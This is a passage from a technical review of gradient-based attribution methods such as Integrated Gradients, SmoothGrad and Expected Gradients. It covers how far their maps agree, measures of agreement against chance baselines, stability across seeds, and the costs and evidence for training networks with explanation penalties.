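Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe the same disagreements in another way. They imagine fitting a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input, and reading the explanation off the fitted weights. For gradient-based methods, the fit minimises the average squared difference between the gradients of the network and those of the linear model. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the constant with the smallest average squared distance to a set of values is their mean. So the best weights are the average gradient over the neighbourhood, and each choice of neighbourhood produces a different method:

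- Gaussian noise around x gives SmoothGrad, and letting the noise shrink to nothing gives the plain gradient.
- Multiplying x by a random number between 0 and 1 gives IG from zero. If the random number lies between a and 1, and a approaches 1, the result is gradient × input.

In this second case, the gradient is with respect to each feature's random multiplier, so the chain rule brings in the factor xᵢ. For a linear model, IG and gradient × input therefore return wᵢxᵢ, rather than the wᵢ one might expect from a linear fit. A small change to the loss removes the factor, turning IG into the average gradient along the line and gradient × input into the plain gradient. Han and colleagues recommend this change for continuous data. The change suits someone who wants to recover the model's weights, but anyone who wants to divide the output among the features needs the factor for completeness.

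They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over the whole input space. The proof finds the input where the explanation does worst and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. That input may look nothing like real data, so the theorem doesn't show that explanations fail, or that two methods disagree, on realistic inputs. If the model being explained is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

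Han and colleagues tested their account on life-expectancy and home-equity-loan data. For a network with three hidden layers of eight units, trained on the life-expectancy data, the maps formed two clusters. One contained the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and the other contained IG, gradient × input, occlusion and two other methods that switch features off. The clusters are divided by the input factor rather than by the use of gradients. The network's test error was only about 16% below that of linear regression, so its function was probably close to linear, and in a linear model the two clusters differ only by the input factor.

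Their next test perturbed the features each method had ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, the cluster of methods with an input factor did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A perturbation test can therefore favour a method simply because both use the same kind of neighbourhood.

### Changing how the input is encoded

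The input factor also makes some maps depend on where the zero of the input scale lies. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. The two networks have the same weights and differ only in their first-layer biases. If every input shifts by m, changing each bias from b to b − w·m cancels the shift, so both networks give the same output and the same gradient for every image.

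The plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but gradient × input, LRP and IG from an all-zero baseline each gave different maps for the two. IG from a black image gave the same map for both, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the images and the distances stayed the same. When Kindermans and colleagues instead shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern, the pattern appeared in the IG map. They had defined the black baseline as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it didn't include the checkerboard. If the baseline is shifted in the same way as the images, every distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ and every gradient along the line stays the same, so the IG map can't change. The experiment is a good reason to preprocess the baseline in the same way as the data, but a weaker reason to distrust IG.

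Such a shift also introduces biases into a bias-free network, since b − w·m is generally nonzero even when b is zero. IG then equals gradient × input when both are measured from the shifted zero, but no longer when they are measured from the new one. Developers of image classifiers commonly subtract the average colour of the training images from each input, so an input of zero represents that colour rather than black.

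Plain gradients have the opposite weakness. They ignore shifts but depend on the units. If x₁ changes from metres to centimetres, its values become 100 times larger and its derivative 100 times smaller, while the product of distance and derivative stays the same. The linear model 3x₁ + x₂ at (1.1, 2), with data mean (1, 0), shows both effects:

| Method | Original encoding | x₁ shifted by −1 | x₁ in units a tenth the size |
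|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) |
| Gradient × input, IG from zero | (3.3, 2) | (0.3, 2) | (3.3, 2) |
| EG | (0.3, 2) | (0.3, 2) | (0.3, 2) |

The model makes the same predictions in all three columns. Shifting x₁ reverses the ranking under gradient × input, and changing its units reverses the ranking under the plain gradient. EG gives the same map each time because its baselines are data points, which are shifted and rescaled with the input.

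## Measuring agreement, and how far ordinary models show it

Most trained networks meet none of the conditions that guarantee two maps will match, so one has to compute both maps on real inputs and compare them. The measured agreement depends on several earlier choices, which makes it hard to compare studies that chose differently.

### Preparing the maps

Both maps must explain the same output for the same class, such as the logit of the predicted class. A comparison across two models should cover only inputs on which both predict the same class.

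The next choice, between signed and absolute scores, can decide the result on its own. Suppose a linear model's weights and inputs are both scattered evenly around zero. Gradient × input multiplies each weight by an input that is negative as often as positive, so its signed scores have no correlation with the plain gradient. If the weights and inputs are independent and Gaussian, the absolute scores of the two maps correlate at about 0.62.

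A colour pixel has three scores and a word embedding has hundreds, so users usually combine them into one score per pixel or word. If one pixel has channel scores (3, −3, 1) and another has (2, 1, 0), adding the signed scores gives 1 and 3, which ranks the second pixel higher. Adding the absolute scores gives 7 and 3, which ranks the first higher. Only the signed sum preserves completeness. For words, the signed sum works for IG and gradient × input, because their scores are in units of output. Plain gradient scores are not in those units, so people often use the length of the gradient vector instead of a sum. That length has no sign, which leaves only absolute scores to compare.

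One can compare two methods' maps for each input and average the results, or average each method's maps over all inputs and compare the two averages. The second approach tends to show more agreement because averaging cancels differences on individual inputs.

### The measures

Krishna and colleagues turned what their interviewees looked for into six measures. Four of them use each map's top k features, which are the k features with the largest absolute scores:

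- *Feature agreement* is the number of features that appear in both top-k sets, divided by k.
- *Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both maps.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both maps.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same sign and the same position.

The other two cover all features, or a set the user cares about. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the fraction of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient, which for n features without ties is

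ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two maps. Other studies use Kendall's coefficient, which subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order, D, from the number in the same order, C:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1. Pearson's coefficient works on the scores themselves, with ā and b̄ as the means of the two maps:

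r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)²)

These measures can conflict on a single pair of maps, such as a = (10, 4, 3, 2, 1) and b = (10, −3, 4, 1, 2). Both have features 1, 2 and 3 on top, so feature agreement at k = 3 is perfect. Feature 2 changes sign, which lowers sign agreement to 0.67. Only feature 1 keeps its position, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0.33. The remaining measures depend on whether the signs count:

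| Measure | Absolute scores | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kendall | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Pearson | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Agreement between these two maps can range from 0.2 to 1, depending on how it is measured. Pearson correlation is high because both maps give feature 1 a score of 10, which outweighs their disagreement on the other features. Feature agreement also varies with k. It is 1 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2, 1 at k = 3 and 0.75 at k = 4. Researchers should therefore choose the measure and k before looking at the maps.

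### What two unrelated maps would score

If two maps rank n features at random, each feature in the first map's top k has a k/n chance of being in the second map's top k, so the expected feature agreement is k/n. The chance that a feature has the same position in both maps is 1/n. If the signs are also random, with positive and negative equally likely, the signed versions are half as large. The table applies this to two datasets that Krishna and colleagues used: COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and AG News, whose texts average about 44 words.

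| Measure | By chance | COMPAS, k = 5 | AG News, k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | k/n | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | k/(2n) | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | 1/n | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1/(2n) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any of the correlations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

COMPAS has seven features, so any two top-five sets share at least three, and feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. To compare datasets, one can subtract the chance level from the feature agreement and divide by the difference between 1 and the chance level. A feature agreement of 0.8 on COMPAS then becomes 0.30, while 0.61 on AG News becomes 0.48.

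Random rankings are too weak a baseline for images, because maps can share structure unrelated to what the network learned. The first version of *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a test that randomised all the weights of the image classifier ResNet-50. The maps from one LRP variant still had a rank correlation of 0.906 with the original maps, and those from DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.664. A stricter baseline is therefore the agreement between maps of the trained network and maps of a randomised copy. Another is the agreement between one method's map for an input and the other method's map for a different input, which reveals cases where the same features rank highest whatever the input.

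### What a method scores against itself

A method that uses random samples won't reproduce its own map exactly, and two methods can't be expected to agree better than each agrees with itself. Published figures on how well EG maps agree across baseline draws are hard to find, but the running example illustrates the problem. With (0, 0) and (2, 1) as equally likely baselines, the exact EG map at (2, 1) is (0.5, 0.25), so x₁ ranks first. An estimate from ten draws ranks x₁ first only 82% of the time, and two such estimates give the same order about 70% of the time. With 100 draws, the order is wrong less than once in a thousand runs. Networks with many features of similar importance will need far more draws.

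Some models may need more samples than others to produce stable maps. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested this on networks that differed only in their initial weights. They raised the number of samples or integration steps until the next increase no longer halved the instability of the maps. For IG on 20 news classifiers, one model met this criterion at 25 steps, most at 100, and two needed 300.

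Retraining is the other source of variation. If one method gives different maps for two networks that differ only in their random seed, a similar difference between two methods on one network isn't remarkable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested this on a small scale with DistilBERT, a compact language model, ranking words by attention weights rather than gradients. After fine-tuning for sentiment classification with five different seeds, 14.5% of the pairs it examined were unstable. Adding random noise to the attention weights instead of retraining made 88% unstable, and the rankings from different copies had an average Spearman correlation of 0.637. The noise was much larger than the weight changes from fine-tuning, so the 14.5% figure is a better indication of how much changing the seed matters.

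### Tables, news texts and photographs

Krishna and colleagues applied their six measures to plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and IG, and to LIME and KernelSHAP, which perturb the input and fit a simple model to the outputs. On COMPAS they explained 1,482 test predictions of a ReLU network with four hidden layers. They used 1,500 samples for SmoothGrad and 1,500 steps for IG, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement.

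The gradient methods split into two pairs. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with IG, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The split appeared for every measure and every k, in both logistic regression and the network. For logistic regression with a zero baseline, the split follows from the formulas for linear models. The network had the same test accuracy as logistic regression, 0.84, so its function may have been close to linear. Han and colleagues found two clusters on life-expectancy data that divide the methods in the same way.

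Even so, agreement varied greatly across defendants. Of the 15 pairs among the six methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, a loan dataset with 20 features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features allow more possible rankings. More features also lower the rank agreement expected by chance, here from 1/7 to 1/20, so a lower raw figure on German Credit doesn't by itself show that the methods are further apart.

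On AG News, Krishna and colleagues explained 7,600 predictions of an LSTM text classifier that was right 90.67% of the time. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 in most cases, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But both measures require a word to have exactly the same rank in two explanations, which is a strict criterion among 44 words, and a rank agreement of 0.1 is still about four times the chance level.

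The gradient methods did not split on the news classifier as they had on COMPAS. The plain gradient and gradient × input, which disagreed strongly on COMPAS, shared 61% of their top 11 words. This may be because the columns of a table differ widely in scale, so multiplying by the input changes their ranking, while word embeddings are more similar in size. IG had the lowest rank correlation with the other gradient methods, though it was closer to them than to LIME or KernelSHAP.

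On photographs, the IG and SmoothGrad maps for a ResNet-18 had a rank correlation of 0.001 over all pixels, and the correlations for other pairs of gradient methods were little higher. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole image regions instead of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues conclude that agreement may depend on how finely one divides the image, although the two comparisons also involve different methods. Their definition of rank correlation doesn't specify whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores. If the scores are signed and the pixel values are centred on zero, even a linear model would show a correlation near zero.

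They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of COMPAS maps, chosen to cover various levels of agreement, and asked which map they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third whether the map matched their intuition.

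### Equally good models can disagree in different ways

All of these figures come from one trained network per dataset. Müller and colleagues asked whether the same pairs of methods disagree after retraining. They trained 100 small ReLU networks on each of three tables (measurements of dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 recurrent networks on AG News. Within a dataset, the networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy, which left between 20 and 100 per dataset. The output probabilities of these networks were almost indistinguishable.

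For each network, they ranked the ten pairs of the five methods from most to least agreement, then compared these rankings between networks using Kendall's τ. If every network had the same ranking, τ would be 1.

| Measure of disagreement | AG News | Dry beans | Breast tumours | Radar signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k features | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.65 ± 0.26 | 0.66 ± 0.31 | 0.63 ± 0.28 |
| Top-k features and signs | 0.63 ± 0.10 | 0.57 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.37 | 0.73 ± 0.24 |
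| Euclidean distance | 0.77 ± 0.29 | 0.69 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.11 |

The averages are moderate to high, but the spread is wide, so some networks have a very different pattern from others. The averages also leave out every τ that was not statistically significant. With only ten items to rank, this removes the weakest correlations, so the true consistency is probably lower. The small tabular networks were no more consistent than the text classifiers, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested.

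The choice of measure changed the conclusion about plain gradients and IG. They were the second most similar pair by Euclidean distance on all three tables, in every network, but the least similar pair by top-k features on beans and tumours, in the median network. The size of the scores probably explains much of this difference. Müller and colleagues computed gradients of the softmax probability, which keeps the gradient and IG scores small, while LIME and KernelSHAP gave maps that could lie more than 1 apart. Two maps of small numbers are close in Euclidean distance even if they rank the features differently.

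When two methods agree on one trained copy of a model, the finding applies only to that copy. To make a claim about an architecture or a dataset, researchers need to train models from several random seeds, and should report the spread in agreement between them as well as the average.

### Half a million genetic variants

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, worked on a much larger scale. They trained networks with three hidden layers to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. They compared saliency (their name for the plain gradient), Gradient SHAP (which estimates EG by sampling), DeepLIFT and IG. For every method that needs a baseline, they used the most common genotype at each position.

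To test the methods, the researchers planted 400 artificial variants with known effects and counted how many ranked in the top 1%. They also doubled the input by adding shuffled decoy variants, and estimated precision from the number of decoys that ranked highly. To measure how much the scores varied between training runs, they retrained the network ten times and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by the mean score for that variant.

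| Method | Dominant variants found | Recessive variants found | Precision | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 99% | 15% | 0.916 | 0.383 |
| Gradient SHAP | 40% | 1% | 0.768 | 0.451 |
| DeepLIFT | 39% | 1% | 0.768 | 0.456 |
| IG | 39% | 1% | 0.768 | 0.457 |

IG, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT have almost identical results, but this is weak evidence that they agree in general, because with a single baseline Gradient SHAP is a sampled version of IG, and DeepLIFT also multiplies by the difference from that baseline. The baseline is the most common genotype, so a person who has that genotype gets a score of exactly zero for the variant under all three methods. This lowers the average score of any variant that few people carry, which may be why the three methods missed most of the dominant variants.

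The effect of smoothing supports this reading. SmoothGrad averages over noisy inputs, which makes the difference from the baseline non-zero for everyone. With smoothing, all three methods found 99% of the dominant variants and 24% of the recessive ones, and their precision rose to about 0.85. Smoothing hardly changed the plain gradient's results.

The variation between seeds gives a reference level. A typical variant's score varied by about 40% of its mean between retrained networks, even after averaging over some 33,000 people. By this measure the plain gradient was the most stable method. The caption of a supplementary table gives the opposite order, with the plain gradient three to four times as variable as the rest. The caption apparently describes the spread without dividing by the mean, so here too a difference in units can look like a difference in stability.

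### Stability depends on the method and on the measure

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that any claim that a model's explanations are stable must name the attribution method. If they are right, a developer can't count on avoiding these problems by choosing a model whose explanations are stable under one method. They don't ask that methods agree, only that a result from one method not be treated as a result about the model in general.

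Their evidence comes from three networks that classify chest X-rays. The maps came from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both use gradients to weight the activations of a late convolutional layer, giving a coarse heatmap. They compared each network's maps from before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They measured stability mainly by overlap, which is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. They also reported the Pearson correlation between the two maps.

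| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by overlap under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but only the top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods. Two closely related methods tested on one dataset are also too little to support a general claim. Still, a single reversal is enough to refute the idea that stability depends only on the network.

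The correlations show that a claim of stability has to name the measure as well as the method, a conclusion that goes further than the paper's own argument. By correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods, and InceptionV3 has the lowest value under LayerCAM, where its overlap is highest. Chance may account for part of this conflict. If two unrelated maps each highlight a fraction q of the image, their expected overlap is about q/(2 − q), which is 0.33 for half the image and 0.67 for four fifths. A network with broad heatmaps can therefore have a high overlap even when its maps don't resemble each other much.

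### Transformers and language models

Direct comparisons of gradient-based maps on large language models are still rare. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that variants of IG seem to agree strongly on MIB, a benchmark for locating the internal parts of a language model that produce a behaviour. It infers from this that the activations change at a fairly even rate from the baseline to the input. The comparison covers only variants of IG, so it doesn't show that IG agrees with the plain gradient.

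Agreement also looks strong when the features are few and the scores are averages. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP gave very similar overall rankings of a neural time-series model's input channels, as measured by Spearman and Pearson correlations and cosine similarity. Methods that rank whole channels similarly can still disagree about which moments in a recording mattered.

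All the models in this section had ordinary training, without any term in the loss to bring the methods together.

### Equal benchmark scores, different maps

Many benchmarks score each method against an outside standard, such as the outline of the object in a photograph. Two methods can get the same score with dissimilar maps. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, with the object in the first two, and the methods produce the maps (4, 1, 3, 2) and (1, 4, 2, 3). Each map has half its total attribution, its highest pixel, and one of its top two pixels on the object. But the maps have no top-two pixel in common, and their Spearman correlation is −1.

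*Playing the network backward* uses three localisation scores of this kind on 565 photographs. The revised version reports results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the older convolutional network VGG-16. The last column gives a separate measure, the largest relative change in a map when small random noise is added to the image.

| Network and method | Share of score on object | Top pixel on object | Top 1,000 pixels on object | Change under noise |
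|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.816 | 0.300 |
| ViT-B/16, AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.456 |
| VGG-16, plain gradient | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.688 | 1.212 |
| VGG-16, IG | 0.550 | 0.770 | 0.706 | 1.132 |
| ViT-B/16, plain gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 1.290 |
| ViT-B/16, IG | 0.458 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 1.090 |

LRP-γ and AttnLRP, two variants of LRP, put the same average share of their scores on the object, but their maps were not the same for every image. AttnLRP's maps changed one and a half times as much as LRP-γ's in response to noise, whereas identical maps would have changed equally. The researchers had also chosen both methods' settings for good localisation on a separate set of 50 images, which would tend to bring their localisation scores together even if their maps differed.

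Plain gradients and IG have similar localisation scores on VGG-16 but not on the vision transformer, where IG's highest-valued pixel lies on the object in 51% of images, compared with 36% for plain gradients. A large gap in scores proves that the maps differ, but when the gap is small, only a direct comparison of the maps, image by image, can show whether they agree.

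## Choosing the method to train with

Ordinary training rarely brings the methods' maps together, so a developer who adds an explanation loss has to choose which method's maps to penalise. The choice determines which kinds of reliance the penalty can detect. It also largely sets the price of training, because every step has to compute the maps afresh. One can count that price in gradients per training example:

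| Training method | Gradients per example | Baseline | Weak spot of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | none | features on a flat stretch |
| IG | 20 to 300 | one fixed input | features equal to the baseline |
| EG | k, one per sampled baseline | training data | noisy maps when k is low |
| Gradient × input, network without biases | 1 | zero | features near zero |
| Grad-CAM | 1, at a late layer | none | anything finer than its heatmap |

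Grad-CAM works only on networks with convolutional layers, and scores regions of an image instead of single pixels.

### Plain gradients

Ross and colleagues add this penalty to the usual loss:

λ · Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ )²

Here pₙₖ is the probability of class k for example n, and Aₙᵢ is 1 if a person has marked feature i as irrelevant for that example and 0 otherwise. The loss uses the gradient of the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. Ross and colleagues found this slightly more stable than using only the predicted class.

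A two-class model shows why the choice of output matters. If p is the sigmoid of a logit z, the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to z is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.99 this is −0.98, so the penalty acts at nearly full strength on examples that the model classifies confidently. The derivative of the probability is only about 0.01 there, as is the derivative of the ordinary training loss, in magnitude, when the prediction is correct. A penalty on either would have almost no effect. At p = 0.5, however, the derivative of the summed version is zero, however steeply the logit changes with the input. Later papers describe the loss differently. Erion and colleagues write it with the gradient of the training loss, and Hesse and colleagues with the log of the output logit. A reimplementation may therefore not match the original.

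In the main experiment, on digits with a misleading grey patch, the penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits. A second experiment joined 100 tumour records to measurements of iris flowers, with one species for each diagnosis. The network averaged 92% on test data, but 81% once the researchers removed the flower measurements. With a penalty on those four features, it did almost equally well with and without them. Both experiments test the model's behaviour directly, by changing the suspect features and counting errors, and a map alone can't replace that test. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), a paper on training with human-marked regions, treats the marks as weak guidance and warns that overlap between map and marks doesn't establish that the model causally relies on those regions.

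Validation accuracy can't show when the penalty's weight, λ, is high enough, because a validation set from the same source contains the same misleading patch. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss have similar magnitudes, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. A person doesn't have to mark every example. On a toy dataset of coloured squares, where either of two rules gave the right answer, marking about 5% of the examples made the network switch rules. A total of 50 marked examples (0.2%) was enough when every training batch included some of them.

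The researchers chose to shrink gradients at irrelevant features rather than enlarge them at relevant ones. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

### What a gradient in the loss costs

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) counts the linear operations, such as matrix multiplications, in training with a gradient penalty. For a network with L layers, the ordinary loss needs 2L − 1 of them per step, and penalising the gradient of an output adds 3L − 1. A step therefore takes about two and a half times as many operations with one output penalised, and about 16 times as many with ten penalised separately. For ReLU networks, the paper gives a shortcut that removes almost a third of the operations when there are many outputs. Ross and colleagues add up the log-probabilities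 before taking the gradient, so they need only one gradient for any number of classes.

If the penalty is the squared length of the gradient, it can be approximated with less computation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) computes the gradient once to find its direction, moves the input a small step that way, and penalises the resulting change in the output. This takes two ordinary backward passes and was considerably faster than double backpropagation on large networks. The same method could also work for Ross and colleagues' penalty, if one moves only the marked features.

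*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a penalty related to the plain-gradient penalty, but applies it to a network's internal representation of the input and penalises gradients most strongly along the dimensions that carry a shortcut. Part of the penalty depends on second derivatives, so the method uses the smooth activation function GELU instead of ReLU.

### Integrated Gradients

A developer can use IG to set a target for a feature's contribution, which is hard to do with a gradient. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised the squared difference between the IG scores of chosen words and a target value. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic Wikipedia comments and set a target of zero for words that name social groups. Without the penalty, the classifier gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight"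 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144.

The penalty didn't lower accuracy on the original comments (0.958, against 0.955 without it). The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the model scores a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. On artificial sentences that differed only in the group they named, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.952. Replacing all the group names with one placeholder is much simpler and gave an AUC of 0.930 on the artificial sentences, but it lowered accuracy on the original comments to 0.939.

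Training took 30 minutes with 50 points on the IG path, 6 minutes with 10 points, and 1 minute with the ordinary loss. Each point therefore added roughly half the time of an ordinary training run. Training would probably have been even slower if Liu and Avci had not treated the points on the path as constants. This shortcut meant that the penalty had no direct effect on the word embeddings, which changed only through the ordinary loss.

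Some developers of small language models train a model once, compute its IG scores on the training data, and use those scores as targets in a second round of training. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) points out that these targets inherit any bias of the first model. The approach is therefore a poor fit for removing a shortcut that the first model has already learned.

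### One training step with Expected Gradients

EG spreads the work of IG over many training steps. For one batch of examples, a step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the batch and compute the task loss.
2. Give each input x a set of k baselines x′. Erion and colleagues take them from the same batch by shifting it k times, so the program reads no extra data.
3. For each pair, draw a random α between 0 and 1 and form the point x′ + α(x − x′).
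4. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at that point, and keep a record of the computation.
5. Multiply each gradient by x − x′ and average over the k baselines. This gives an estimated map for each input.
6. Apply the penalty to the maps, multiply it by λ, and add it to the task loss.
7. Differentiate the total with respect to the parameters, going back through the recorded computation, and update them.

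With an adjustable weight, the running example becomes f = w·min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂. In one training step, k is 1, the input is (2, 1) and the baseline drawn is (0, 0). If α is 0.3, the point is (0.6, 0.3), the gradient is (w, 0.5) and the map is (2w, 0.5). A squared penalty on x₁'s attribution is then 4w², which pushes w towards zero. If α is 0.7, the point lies on the flat stretch, where x₁'s attribution is zero, so the penalty does not change w.

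When the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 1) are equally likely, the one-sample penalty averages w², while the penalty on the exact EG map is w²/4. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average when samples differ, so a one-sample penalty also penalises the variance between samples.

Erion and colleagues report that one-sample EG and Ross and colleagues' method ran at nearly the same speed and used nearly the same memory when training the image network VGG-16 on photographs of skin lesions. Both were slower than ordinary training.

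### A benchmark that mixes rates and contributions

Erion and colleagues argue that methods with better maps make better penalties, and support their choice of EG with 18 benchmark measures on artificial data. The data have 60 features, some in groups of three near-copies, and the correct output is a linear function of the features. One measure replaces features with their averages, starting with those the map ranks as least positive, and records how high the output stays. Another ranks features by absolute score. Higher values are better on both measures.

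| Method | Keeping positive features | Keeping features with large absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| EG | 3.731 | 0.906 |
| IG | 3.667 | 0.905 |
| Plain gradient | 0.096 | 0.838 |
| Random scores | 0.033 | 0.593 |

The plain gradient does hardly better than chance on the signed measure but comes close to EG on the absolute one. We would expect this contrast from a linear function whose features are spread evenly around zero, because its gradients and contributions agree far better in absolute size than in sign.

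Hesse and colleagues found a similar pattern on photographs with the image network AlexNet. On a signed measure, the plain gradient scored 3.62, random maps 3.68 and IG 7.57. On an absolute measure, the gradient scored 20.78, random maps 14.12 and IG 25.22. The gradient's low signed scores don't show that it makes a bad penalty, especially when the penalty squares the attributions and so discards their signs.

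EG's lead over IG is small. Erion and colleagues give a p-value of 0.00007 for it, which is the chance of winning at least 17 of 18 fair coin tosses. But the 18 measures aren't independent, because they all use the same data and many are variants of one another.

### Smoothness, graphs and sparsity

The more direct evidence comes from training. Erion and colleagues tried three penalties, none of which needs a person to mark features. For images, they penalised differences between the scores φ of neighbouring pixels:

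Σ |φ(i+1, j) − φ(i, j)| + |φ(i, j+1) − φ(i, j)|

They first divided each map by its standard deviation so that the network could not lower the penalty just by shrinking all its scores. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then added noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the EG-trained network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, and more accurate than a network trained with the same penalty on plain gradients. However, EG training lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.93 to 0.85.

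That result comes from a λ chosen with a allowed loss of up to ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers allowed a loss of only one point, the EG-trained network reached 0.925 on clean images, compared with 0.930 for the ordinary one, and both penalties improved robustness only slightly. On handwritten digits, the researchers write in their supplement that the two penalties performed similarly, although in a figure caption there they say EG did better. Most of the evidence for EG over plain gradients on images therefore comes from the setting that lost eight points of accuracy.

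The second penalty uses a graph of related features:

Σ Wᵢⱼ · (mᵢ − mⱼ)²

Here mᵢ is the average absolute score of feature i over the data, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between features i and j. Erion and colleagues used a network of interacting genes to predict how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. Over ten training runs, the penalty on EG maps improved predictions significantly. A randomly rewired network gave no improvement, so the biological information must have mattered. The same penalty on plain gradients gave no significant improvement either.

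The third penalty favours models that rely on few features. It rewards a high Gini coefficient of the average absolute scores, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all features score the same and close to 1 when only one feature has a nonzero score. The models were trained on only 100 people to predict ten-year survival from 118 medical features. Over 200 random draws of those people, the EG penalty gave sparser and more accurate models than penalties on the weights. The Gini penalty on plain gradients made the models sparser, but no more accurate than the weight penalties did.

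### How many baselines are enough?

Erion and colleagues state that one baseline per example (k = 1) is enough, because the noise averages out over many training steps. They used one for images, but 10 in the gene experiment and all 100 available people in the survival experiment, so their results support the claim only for images.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the survival experiment in 2021, again with 200 random subsamples of 100 people, and varied k. They compared EG with gradient × input on a network without biases, where gradient × input equals IG from a zero baseline. With one gradient per example, the bias-free network predicted better than EG or either of two plain-gradient penalties. EG needed about 32 baselines to match it, and did slightly better with more. They tuned λ for k = 1 and kept it for larger k, so EG might have needed fewer baselines if λ had been tuned separately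 for each k.

The form of the penalty may explain why one baseline wasn't enough here. Noise in the scores averages out over training steps only if the penalty sums them directly, and the sparsity penalty takes their absolute values first. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 in a linear model, and the baselines are equally likely to lie 1 above or 1 below its value. The exact EG score is 0, but every one-sample score is 1 or −1, so its absolute value is always 1. The penalty then treats a feature that contributes nothing as important, and more training steps don't correct this.

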